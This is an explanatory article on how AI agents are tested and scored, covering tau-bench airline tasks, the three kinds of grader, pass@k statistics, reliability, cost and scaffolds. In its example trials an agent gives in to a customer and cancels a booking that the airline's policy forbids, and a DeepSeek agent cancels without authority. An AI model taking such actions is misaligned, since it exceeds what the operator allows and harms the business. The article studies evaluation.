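# Testing AI agents: common mistakes, and why human scoring is used alongside automated tools

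## How an AI agent is tested and scored

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and acting on an environment to reach a goal. Unlike a plain chatbot, which takes in text and gives back text, an agent can also look up a customer's record, run a program, edit a file or cancel an airline booking, then use the result to choose its next step. Developers test agents to see whether a new version works better than the old one, and researchers test them to compare models. Both give the agent a task with a known goal, record what it does and score the result.

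Testing a language model on single questions is simpler than testing an agent. The tester sends a question and compares the answer with the correct one. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a question about a company's third-quarter revenue, where checking for an exact match of the figures is enough.

That comparison is not enough for agents. An agent takes many steps, and an early mistake spoils the later ones: if it looks up the wrong reservation, it will cancel the wrong trip even if it carries out the cancellation correctly. It also changes things outside the conversation, so the tester has to check more than its closing message. Several routes may lead to the same goal (the agent can open the customer's profile first, or the reservation), so a tester can't simply compare its steps with a model answer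 line by line. The same agent may also handle the same job differently on two occasions, because language models normally choose their words partly by chance. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* that testing therefore has to cover a whole sequence of decisions in a changing environment, and not only the text that a model produces.

### One trial from start to finish

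One example is tau-bench, a set of customer-service tests released in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In each test, an agent talks with a simulated customer, follows a written company policy and uses tools to work on a database. The original set covered a shop and an airline. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presented the successor, tau2-bench, which keeps both and adds a telephone company. The airline database in tau2-bench contains 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read this database and six that change it.

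The airline part of tau2-bench has 50 tasks. Each task is a test case with a starting situation and a rule for success. In the first task, reprinted in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), a customer called Emma Kim wants to cancel reservation EHGLP3. If the agent refuses, she is to mention that someone told her she didn't need insurance. She is not to accept a cancellation without a refund. According to a listing of the tasks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, the task tests whether the agent refuses a forbidden cancellation even when the customer brings up the insurance.

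What makes it forbidden is the airline's policy, a document of a few pages that the agent receives before the conversation starts. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must hand the case to a human colleague. Otherwise it may cancel on any one of four grounds:

- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline itself cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is for business class;
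- the customer has travel insurance, and it covers the reason for cancelling.

The policy also sets the current time to 15:00 on 15 May 2024, so that "the last 24 hours" has a definite meaning. Kim's booking meets none of the four conditions, but the cancellation tool doesn't check them and will cancel the booking if the agent calls it. The policy warns the agent that it must check the conditions itself.

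A language model can't open a database by itself. It produces text, which can include requests to use tools, and other software carries out those requests. The software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs it in a loop is called the scaffold. In tau2-bench the scaffold is simple: a short instruction to help the customer and always follow the policy, the policy itself, the list of tools, and a rule that the agent may send a message or call one tool in each turn, but not both.

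A second language model plays Emma Kim from a script that the agent never sees. Its instructions are to write one message at a time, give out information only as the agent asks for it, and invent nothing that isn't in the script.

A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task. In this trial, Kim starts by asking to cancel her reservation. The agent has to obtain her user number, the reservation number and her reason for cancelling. It then calls a tool that reads the reservation. The scaffold runs the call and returns the database's reply to the model as new text. The agent can now work out when she booked, in which class and with what insurance. A correct agent tells her that it can't cancel. Kim answers with her line about the insurance. The agent has to refuse again, because the policy makes no exception for customers who received bad advice. When the conversation is over, the model playing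 the customer outputs a marker that ends it.

The trial can also go wrong at exactly this point. The agent gives way, calls the cancellation tool, and says a friendly goodbye.

Either way, the trial produces a log, the full record of prompts, model replies, tool calls, tool results, cost and timing. Other writers call this a transcript, trace or trajectory. The trial also produces an outcome, which is the state of the environment when the trial ends, as opposed to what the agent says it did. In Anthropic's example, an agent says "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In Kim's case, the correct outcome is that her reservation stands and the database is the same as before she wrote.

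To run fifty such conversations, testers use a harness, which is software that runs the trials, records them, calls the grader and adds up the scores. A grader is whatever turns a trial into a score. Inspect Evals' *Tau2* is a ready-made version of the benchmark for one such harness. One command starts the airline tasks with a model the tester chooses, and another opens the logs. In the page's example, a run of the airline tasks with GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's small models, might use about 60 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

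An agent's results can vary from one run to the next, so testers often give it several trials at each task. The public ranking for tau2-bench uses four, according to Inspect Evals. Testers can report the average success rate or a stricter figure such as pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed.

### The score belongs to the model and the scaffold together

Anthropic's guide says explicitly that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and its scaffold working together, although people commonly call the result the model's score. (The guide calls the scaffold an "agent harness", which is easy to confuse with the harness that runs the tests.) Changing the instructions, the tools or the rules of the loop produces a different agent, even if the model stays the same.

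*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) includes two trials that illustrate this. The task closely resembles Emma Kim's. A customer wants to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia, but only if the ticket is refundable, and claims that an earlier representative approved it. None of the four grounds is met, because the booking is in economy, has no insurance and is more than 24 hours old, the airline hasn't cancelled the flight, and the customer's reason is a change of plans.

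Both trials use the same DeepSeek model. In the first, the agent runs without added software and wrongly treats the booking as inside the 24-hour window. The customer agrees to the cancellation, expecting a full refund, and the agent cancels. In the second, the agent runs inside the paper's own system for controlling what an agent has authority to do. It recognises that the booking is too old and meets no other condition, explains this, and offers to pass the request to a human. The reservation stays in place. The first trial scores 0 and the second 1. Two trials are far too few to prove that the added software made the difference, since the agent without it might have got it right on another attempt. Even so, a results table with a single row for "DeepSeek" could not show the two setups separately.

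### When the customer has to act too

In the airline and shop tasks, the customer can only talk. In technical support, the agent often needs the customer to do something, such as restart a phone. The telephone-company tasks in tau2-bench therefore give the simulated customer tools as well, 15 that read the state of a simulated phone and 15 that change it. The agent has to find the fault partly by asking the customer to use them.

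Barres and colleagues built these tasks from small parts. Each part has a function that creates a fault, one that repairs it and usually one that tests whether the repair worked. In one example, the customer's phone shows "No Service" because the set-up has switched on airplane mode and loosened the SIM card. The customer must undo both, and the test checks whether the phone reports a connection. A program combines such parts into 2,285 tasks, and the standard test uses 114 of them. For every combination, the program also checks that the full set of repairs solves the problem and that an incomplete set does not.

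Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the March 2026 version of the benchmark, adds banking tasks in which the agent must search 698 company documents, and voice tests with background noise and interruptions. It also corrects the older airline, shop and telephone tasks.

### Three kinds of grader

A tau2-bench task can use several tests of success. The grader may compare databases, check a particular condition such as the phone's connection, look for information the agent had to give the customer, look for particular tool calls in the log, or decide whether a plain-English statement about the trial is true. Ordinary software can run most of these checks, but a model or a person has to judge the last one. In general, graders are code checks, model judges or human scorers.

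A code check is a grader written as ordinary software, such as a unit test (a small program that tests another program) or a comparison of database states. It checks whatever its programmer specified, usually the outcome. Emma Kim's task includes a list of the actions a correct agent would take. That list is empty, so the database should be the same at the end as at the start, and the comparison fails if the agent has cancelled her reservation.

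Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, uses an even smaller code check on the same benchmark. It takes two facts, whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one, and so sorts every trial into one of four boxes:

| | The agent changed the database | The agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The task called for a change** | correct action | missed action |
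| **The task called for no change** | premature commitment | correct refusal |

Kim's trial can only land in the bottom row.

A model judge is a language model instructed to read a trial and score it. It usually reads the log, or just the conversation, and the tester may also give it the policy or a list of criteria. For example, one task includes the sentence "Agent should refuse to proceed with the cancellation." A model judge would read this sentence along with the log and judge whether the agent refused. Model judges can also compare two trials and pick the better one, or score qualities that are hard to check with a program, such as whether the agent explained the refusal clearly.

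A human scorer does the same work, and can read the log, the policy and the reservation to check whether any of the four grounds applied. For Im's study, two people independently labelled 120 trials from the airline and shop tasks. They judged whether the agent had handled each task correctly, followed the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. People's verdicts on a sample of trials are called human labels, and testers use them as the standard for checking other graders.

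Any grader can give a false pass, such as passing the trial in which the agent wrongly cancelled Kim's booking, or a false fail, such as failing an agent that properly refused.

Testers can use several graders on one task. Anthropic describes schemes that require a pass from every grader, schemes that require the weighted marks to reach a threshold, and mixtures of the two. Even the same task can be scored differently. As Kim's task is written, the score depends on the database and the information given to the customer, but not on the sentence about refusing. The Inspect Evals version scores airline tasks on tool calls and information, and also uses a model to judge whether the agent met the goals written in plain English.

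Much of the software for testing and scoring agents is for sale or free to download. A scoring platform stores test tasks, runs graders over trials and compares versions of an agent. A prompt-logging tool records every model call and tool call an agent makes, in testing or in live use.

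## Four views on who or what should score an agent

Two graders can score the same trial differently, and a developer with limited time has to decide which to build first and which to believe. Some people who test agents put the most trust in code that checks the outcome, some in a model judge, some in a person who reads the log, and some in what happens when real customers use the agent. Hardly anyone relies on one method alone, but they disagree about which result should decide the score when the methods conflict.

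### Code that checks the outcome

Benchmark builders, who write sets of test tasks for many developers to share, argue most firmly for scoring by code. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the original customer-service tests, addresses the problem that agents can take very different routes through the same task. Testers often needed customers to judge whether an agent had solved the problem, and experts to judge whether it had followed the rules. Yao, Shinn and colleagues wanted to replace these "subjective and noisy human judgments" with a comparison of databases.

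That comparison only works if each task has exactly one correct ending, so most of the work is in writing the tasks. If a customer's script doesn't specify which card should receive a refund, two competent agents may leave the database in different states, and one of them will fail the check. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote a script, ran an agent on it, read the log, removed any ambiguity and tried again. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and rechecked every task with a very low success rate.

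One customer in the shop tasks, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If she can only do one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. To succeed, an agent must make only one change to the database, the return of the bottle, and include both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64, in its messages. The database and the messages are each scored 0 or 1, and the two scores are multiplied, so an agent that fails either check gets 0. Human judgement is used only when somebody writes the task, and every later trial reuses it.

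Code checks are also cheap to run and repeatable, and an agent can't persuade them to change a score. Anthropic points out that a team can run automated tests on every change to an agent before any user meets the new version. A developer comparing two versions needs identical work to get the same score each time. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, a report from the data company Scale AI, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave a model judge three identical copies of one piece of work. The judge returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a code check scored all three the same.

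In older advice on testing language models, Anthropic told developers to favour many questions with slightly less reliable automatic scores over fewer questions with careful human scores. It ranked code as the fastest and most reliable scoring method and said of human grading, "Avoid if possible." This reasoning is sound when scoring errors are random, because they partly cancel out over many questions, but it fails when a check makes the same mistake every time, because adding questions only repeats the mistake. The advice also dealt with single answers, where the check might be an exact match with the correct text. A faulty check has many more chances to go wrong when it scores an agent.

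Interest in using ordinary software to grade agents has lasted even as models have improved. In August 2026, the technology publication The Information published *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents* and linked the trend to businesses giving agents longer and more important tasks.

People who favour scoring by code are open about its limits. Yao and colleagues concede that a pass may be necessary for success but not sufficient. An agent might process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database correct. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which is about making such benchmarks harder and broader, accepts that a check on the final state overlooks efficiency and the quality of the conversation, but uses one for simplicity and to keep its results comparable with others. Shi and colleagues add that if only checkable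 outcomes count, testers can only write tasks that have them, so the choice of grader limits what gets tested.

### Model judges

A lot of useful work has no single correct result. Anthropic gives the example of research agents, whose market surveys, company checks before a takeover and scientific reports all need to be "comprehensive" in different ways. A database comparison can't determine whether a report meets that standard, but a model judge can at least read the report.

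The argument became prominent with chatbots. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, noticed that the standard tests of the time, mostly closed questions with short answers, could not distinguish a raw language model from a version trained for conversation, even though users strongly preferred the second. Asking people would have shown the difference, but it was slow and expensive, so the researchers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compare answers instead. They claimed that GPT-4 had the advantages of scoring large numbers of answers and giving a reason for each verdict. They also reported that it agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

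That figure is from 2023 and is now out of date. It concerns chat replies, where the judge can see all of the work. The researchers warned that judges tended to favour whichever answer came first, and longer answers over clearer ones.

Agents are harder to judge because much of the evidence lies outside the text. A judge who reads only Emma Kim's conversation with the airline agent learns that the agent refused to cancel, but not whether her reservation still exists. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, proposed making the judge an agent too, so it could examine the steps the other agent took and the files it produced. They compared scoring an agent only by its final result to testing a student with multiple-choice questions.

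To test the idea, they wrote 55 small AI development tasks and broke them into 365 requirements. One task is to write a script that hides text in images. Its requirements are that the script exists in a particular file, that the images have the right resolution, and that some of them contain the word "FUTURE". Each requirement depends on the one before.

Three human experts first scored three coding agents on these tasks. The two best agents met about 29% of the requirements, counting a requirement only if the agent had also met those it depended on. The third met under 7%. Each of the better agents completed just one whole task, and the third completed none. An all-or-nothing check would therefore have given all three nearly the same score, while scoring by requirement showed a clear gap between them and where each one failed.

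Scoring at this level of detail took the human experts about 58 hours for their first round of verdicts and another 28.5 to reach a consensus through debate, or roughly half an hour per trial. The judging agent cut the time and the cost by about 98% and matched the experts' consensus more closely than a plain model judge did. Zhuge and colleagues called the work a proof of concept, which is fair because it covered only 55 tasks of a single kind.

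Later surveys treat this as the direction of the field. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) says plain model judges fell short because they were biased, reasoned in a single shallow pass, and couldn't check their verdicts against the world. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a November survey that shares the 2024 paper's title, concentrates on the last of these problems. A plain judge scores only the material it is given and can't look for a decisive fact that is missing.

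Some researchers favor model judges even in programming, where code checks are strongest. Researchers at Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, had a model explore a software project and write a list of weighted criteria for a good fix. A second model marked each proposed fix as passing or failing on every criterion. This method ranked fixes better than agent-generated tests did. The comparison did not cover tests written by a project's own programmers, but it shows that a list of criteria can be a useful alternative when a good test is missing. Writing the list takes a powerful model, but a small one can do the marking almost as well, so the main expense comes only once per task.

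A model judge can also use the log and the company's policy to assess every conversation with real customers. A database comparison wouldn't work there because real requests, unlike test tasks, don't come with a correct outcome that an author worked out in advance.

Software companies make large claims for AI judges. Akka's *Evaluation and quality* describes judges that are checked against human grades and then score both recorded and live traffic. Salesforce promotes AI judges for evaluation "at scale", with its own experts "at the helm". In a post, Box asserts that AI is better at grading than at generating, arguing that most people can't recall the year of Magna Carta but will recognise 1215 when they see it. The post is based on a conversation with the chief executive of Braintrust, which sells a scoring platform.

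These are sales claims, and the last one has a known exception. Zheng and colleagues found an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked directly, but graded wrongly after reading other models' incorrect answers. One old example doesn't refute the general claim, but it shows that seeing a candidate answer can mislead a judge as well as help it.

### People who read the logs

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught a course on testing AI products to more than 700 engineers and product managers, think both of these approaches start at the wrong step. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (2025), they argue that a team has to find out how its product fails before it can write a check or instruct a judge. Ordinary software fails in fairly predictable ways, but a language model can fail in more ways than anyone can list beforehand, so a team that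 writes its graders first will be checking for errors it has only imagined.

Husain and Shankar give the example of an assistant for estate agents that might offer viewings of unavailable properties or mix up two kinds of client. An off-the-shelf score for "helpfulness" or "coherence" would miss both errors, and a good result would create unjustified confidence in the product.

Husain and Shankar support a stronger version of the argument with research on criteria drift, in which people change their idea of a good answer as they read more answers. If that is right, the product's owner works out the standard by reading answers, and has no finished standard to give a programmer or a model beforehand. Better models don't remove this difficulty, because even a perfect model could still be solving the wrong problem.

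This is why Husain and Shankar refuse to let a model do the first reading. If users complain of "lag", a model might file the complaints under general performance issues, and the team would never notice that slow replies were a separate problem. Or it might group "app crashes after login" with "login takes too long", although the two need different fixes. Husain and Shankar expect a human reader, but not a model, to notice that a fault appears only when users paste in data from Excel.

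For most small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar recommend giving one expert the final say, such as a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. They call this person a "benevolent dictator". They advise against using outside contractors, who can apply written rules but don't know the users. If an agent books appointments, the expert should check whether the customer now has one, and engineers should check whether the tool call succeeded. Anthropic agrees that the people closest to the users and the product's requirements are best placed to define success.

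Husain and Shankar report spending 60% to 80% of development time on evaluation and error analysis in their own projects. They present their advice, which is based on experience, as "sharp opinions about what works in most cases", and they also sell a course.

They also want code checks wherever a simple rule can catch a fault, and they accept model judges for persistent faults that no rule can capture. They estimate that a model judge needs at least 100 human-labeled examples and weekly upkeep, so a team should build one only for a problem it expects to work on repeatedly. They acknowledge that a large company working across several fields or cultures may need more than one expert.

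The most obvious limit of human scoring is that nobody can read every conversation a busy agent has. Anthropic also notes that reviewers get tired, differ from one another and cover the material unevenly.

### Measurement in real use

The fourth view is that the final measure has to come from the agent's real work. Every method so far can be applied to test tasks, which are only stand-ins for that work. Someone chose each task and wrote its script, and in tau-bench a model plays the customer. Anthropic lists false confidence among the drawbacks of automated tests, since an agent can score well on them even if real users behave differently.

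Live monitoring tracks errors and other signals while customers use the agent. An A/B test sends some users to one version and some to another, normally at random, and compares how many finish what they came to do or come back later. Random assignment tends to even out other differences between the users. A controlled trial can test whether the agent helps at all, by randomly choosing which people or jobs get it.

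This view is put into practice mainly by teams that already run agents, partly because they have little choice. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 such teams between April and November 2025. Fifteen had no curated set of test tasks and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Some worked in regulated fields without public data, where collecting and labelling a test set took months. One team adapted its agent to each client's tools and local ways of speaking, so a shared test set would not have suited any of them.

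Judging an agent by real use has its own problems. Anthropic points out that monitoring finds a problem only after users have encountered it, that an A/B test needs heavy traffic and takes days or weeks, and that few users send feedback, mostly about severe problems. Users can also be satisfied when the agent has done the wrong thing. A real customer in Emma Kim's position would probably be delighted with an agent that broke the airline's policy and refunded her ticket.

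Some consequences appear too late to guide development. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed ran an insurance agent and learned of its mistakes through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. The accompanying survey also found that only 39% of teams compared their agent with existing software or human workers, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. One human resources agent, for example, had replaced a mix of software and human procedures that was hard to measure as a whole.

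### Most teams mix them

In the same survey, 31 developers of agents in live or pilot use answered a question about how they check that the agents' work is correct. Human checking was used by 74%, model judges by 52% and rules written in code by 42%. Respondents could choose several methods, and 39% combined a model judge with human checking. All the interviewed teams that used model judges paired them with human review. On some of these teams, an expert reviewed the cases the judge scored with low confidence and a random sample of those it scored with high confidence.

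Pan and colleagues conclude that human judgement dominates, but thirty-one answers, from a sample that probably leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, can't establish how common each method is across the industry. The human figure also includes experts who approve an agent's proposals before it acts, as well as people who score trials. The answers are better evidence that teams combine methods than of any exact ranking.

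Companies combine scoring methods in different ways. According to Anthropic, the video-editing company Descript began with manual grading, then moved to model judges that apply criteria from its product team, with periodic checks by people. Shi and colleagues start with criteria that professionals write, turn as many as they can into code, and leave the rest to a model judge whose inputs a human expert has verified. *Agent Eval Systems* (Lei, 2026), a framework from the AI company Mercor, lets either a program or an agent score the tested agent by examining its steps, its finished work or the changes it made elsewhere.

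Advice conflicts on where to start when mixing scoring methods. Anthropic recommends writing tests for a planned ability before the agent has it, then improving the agent until it passes. Husain and Shankar say "Generally no" to that practice, except for narrow rules where it is obvious in advance what success looks like, such as never mentioning a competitor. Anthropic's guide recommends using code where possible, model judges where necessary, and people sparingly for extra validation, while Husain and Shankar recommend having a person read the agent's output before anyone builds an expensive grader.

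How much weight each method deserves depends on the answers to six questions:

1. Can one score describe an agent, or does a single number hide differences that matter to the people who will use it?
2. Do the test tasks resemble the work the agent will do?
3. Do automatic checks record success correctly, or do they pass bad trials and fail good ones?
4. Is the final result enough, or must someone read the logs to learn how the agent reached it?
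5. Can a model judge stand in for a human scorer?
6. How far can testers trust human scores, given that people also disagree and make mistakes?

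## Can one score describe an agent?

People who choose between agents have to rank them. A company buying a customer-service agent will sign with one supplier, and a developer must decide whether to release today's version or keep yesterday's. A single success rate summarizes hundreds of trials in one number they can compare. Composite indexes such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, go further by merging the results of many benchmarks into one scale, so people can follow progress over several years even after individual benchmarks become too easy.

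Averages also cancel out some of the luck in single trials. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make software run faster, tested eight agents three times on every task. An agent's result on the same task varied by about 7 to 13 points between trials, but its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last in all three rounds, and only agents with similar scores in the middle of the table changed places.

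A single score can separate strong agents from weak ones, but it is much less useful for separating two agents a few points apart. A buyer also can't tell from the score whether an agent that succeeds at a job today will succeed at the same job tomorrow.

### Two agents that both average 60%

Suppose agent A always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B has a 60% chance on every task, every time. Their average success rates are identical, but five trials at each task would show a large difference:

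| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Average success rate (pass@1)** | 60% | 60% |
| **At least one success in five trials (pass@5)** | 60% | 99% |
| **Success in all five trials (pass^5)** | 60% | 8% |

The figures for B are 1 − 0.4⁵ and 0.6⁵. Which agent is better depends on the job. If a programmer can run B's code against reliable tests and throw away the failures, B will eventually solve almost everything. An airline would do better with A, because it can't issue a refund five times and keep the best attempt, but its staff could learn which requests A fails on and handle those themselves.

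In practice, testers don't know an agent's true chance of success and have to estimate these figures from a limited number of trials. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, set out the usual formulas. If an agent makes m trials at a task and c of them succeed, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and k can't be larger than m. The benchmark's figure is the average over all its tasks. For example, suppose an agent makes four trials at a task and fails only the last one. Three of the six possible pairs of trials contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%. Every pair includes at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

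Bjarnason and colleagues applied the formulas to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects that unit tests score automatically. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two randomness settings, and ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 trials in total. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. With the same 34.4% chance on every task, like agent B, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. It therefore fell between agents A and B: it nearly always solved some tasks, nearly always failed others, and solved many on some runs but not others. A stronger agent, built on the model Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% and solved 49.1% of tasks five times out of five, so it was closer to agent A.

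Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Testers can set it to zero to try to remove the luck, but in this experiment the results still varied from run to run because of rounding in parallel calculations and the way servers group requests. With one of the scaffolds, the zero setting also cut DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a tester who used it would have underestimated the agent as people normally run it.

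### Other kinds of reliability

Repeating the same task tests only one kind of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took a broader definition from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry. They used twelve metrics to measure four properties:

- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task;
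- robustness, or how much of its accuracy survives when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, or how often it breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are.

One metric for consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of an agent's trials at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five trials scores 1, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because its results are equally consistent, so the metric only makes sense alongside a success rate.

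Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from the original tau-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data.

Over those two years, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt the same task. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more realistically, but on GAIA they became no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

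The researchers combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

These results come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and don't cover models released since mid-2026. A model judge decided which trials broke the safety rules. An agent that solved every task every time would also be perfectly consistent, but an agent can have a high success rate and still be inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

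### How much of a score is luck

Even agent A, which never varies, would get a different score on a different set of tasks. If the test tasks are a random sample of the work, the standard error of a success rate p measured on n tasks is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If an agent passes half of the 50 airline tasks in tau2-bench, the standard error of its score is 7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, or about 14 points, so the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks, and even 500 tasks leave a margin of more than 4 points.

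Testers usually give two agents the same tasks, which allows a more precise comparison. If each agent had its own random set of 50 tasks, the margin on the difference between their scores would be about 20 points. In a paired comparison, the tester compares results task by task and ignores tasks on which both agents got the same result. Suppose a new version of an agent solves eight tasks that the old version failed, fails two that the old version solved, and matches it on the other 40. Its score is 12 points higher, and the margin on that difference is about 12 points. That isn't enough to conclude that the new version is better, because a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time if the two versions were equally good.

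Testers can also run more trials, but ten trials on each of 50 tasks are not always as informative as one trial on each of 500 tasks. Agent B has the same chance of success on every task, so an extra trial is as informative as a new task, and running ten trials per task cuts the standard error from 6.9 points to 2.2. Agent A always gets the same result when it repeats a task, so its standard error stays at 6.9 points however many trials the testers run. Counting its 500 trials as 500 tasks would give a margin of error less than a third of the correct size.

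*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) derives the same rule for robots. Repeating the same set-ups reduces the error only to a floor, which only new set-ups can lower. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, ran one model three times and got almost identical scores. According to the paper, that small variation should not be used to judge whether two models differ, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of test questions. The safe method is to average the trials for each task, then calculate the margin of error across tasks. Repeated trials are more useful to a developer who only wants to know whether a change broke something on a fixed set of tasks, since the choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty.

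Repeated trials also show how much of the variation in scores comes from luck. OpenClaw's *ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark from an open-source agent project, analysed 1,080 trials at 40 tasks. It compared seed noise, the variation between one model's repeated trials at the same task, with the differences between models' average scores on that task. Seed noise made up 47.3% of the two combined. On 21 of the 40 tasks it was larger than the differences between models, so ranking models on any one of those tasks would be close to random. The true share of noise is probably higher, because each model's average comes from only three trials and still includes some luck. But the figure applies to scores on individual tasks, and much of the noise cancels out over the whole set.

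The overall score also depends on how much each task counts. When OpenClaw gave more weight to the tasks that separated models best, GPT 5.4 fell from third place to seventh and Claude Opus 4.7 replaced Opus 4.6 in first, with no new trials. OpenClaw's public version keeps 19 tasks, which it chose partly because they reproduce its earlier ranking exactly. The smaller set is cheaper to run, but because of how it was chosen, the agreement between the two rankings is not evidence that either is right.

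Chance variation between runs is large enough to affect published claims. In the SWE-bench Verified experiment, the best and worst of ten runs by the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even with 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported gain of two or three points from a single run may be noise. *Claw-Eval* (2026) measured a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points over three trials on general tasks, and higher values on tasks where the agent converses with a simulated user.

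A score's margin of error does not account for differences in the equipment used to run the test. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers changed only the computing resources available during Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark. Scores differed by 6 points between the most and least generous set-ups, which is often more than the gap between the top agents in public rankings.

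### Accuracy has a price

A scaffold can raise an agent's score by making more attempts. If DeepSWE-preview's scaffold made five attempts at each task and could always pick out a correct one when there was one, the agent's score would rise from 34.4% to 52.9%, at about five times the cost. A ranking based only on accuracy would show the five-attempt version as a better agent.

When agent benchmarks were new, *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued for reporting cost, because rankings that don't control for it encourage researchers to build extremely expensive agents just to reach the top. The paper introduced three simple baseline agents so that researchers could check whether a complicated design was worth its cost, and proposed plotting accuracy against cost.

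Several of the same researchers then did this on a large scale. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. Earlier results were hard to compare because researchers had used different scaffolds. They had tested four or more of the models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. HAL's harness runs any scaffold on hundreds of machines at once and records every model call and its cost.

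For each benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues looked for the agents that gave the best accuracy at a given budget. The most expensive model was among them on only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was among them on seven, though sometimes as the low-cost, low-accuracy option. On a set of data-analysis tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the prices are from September 2025. Other researchers later found errors in some of HAL's grading and cost figures, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single number.

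HAL also compared settings that make a model reason for longer before it acts. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's summary overstates this as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", because the 21 include ties. If extra reasoning made no difference, accuracy would still rise in about half of the comparisons and fall in the other half by chance. The result is good evidence that more reasoning doesn't reliably improve accuracy, but only weak evidence that it reduces it.

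### What a different scaffold changes

HAL found large effects from the scaffold too. A scaffold built for programming beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $171 to test and another $1,577, though their scores differed by only two points. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the cost difference to the scaffold, but the two agents also used different models, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

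Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, three widely used coding scaffolds (which they call "harnesses"). They also reran agents with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold typically changed the result of 13% of tasks from pass to fail or the reverse. Rerunning the same agent also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

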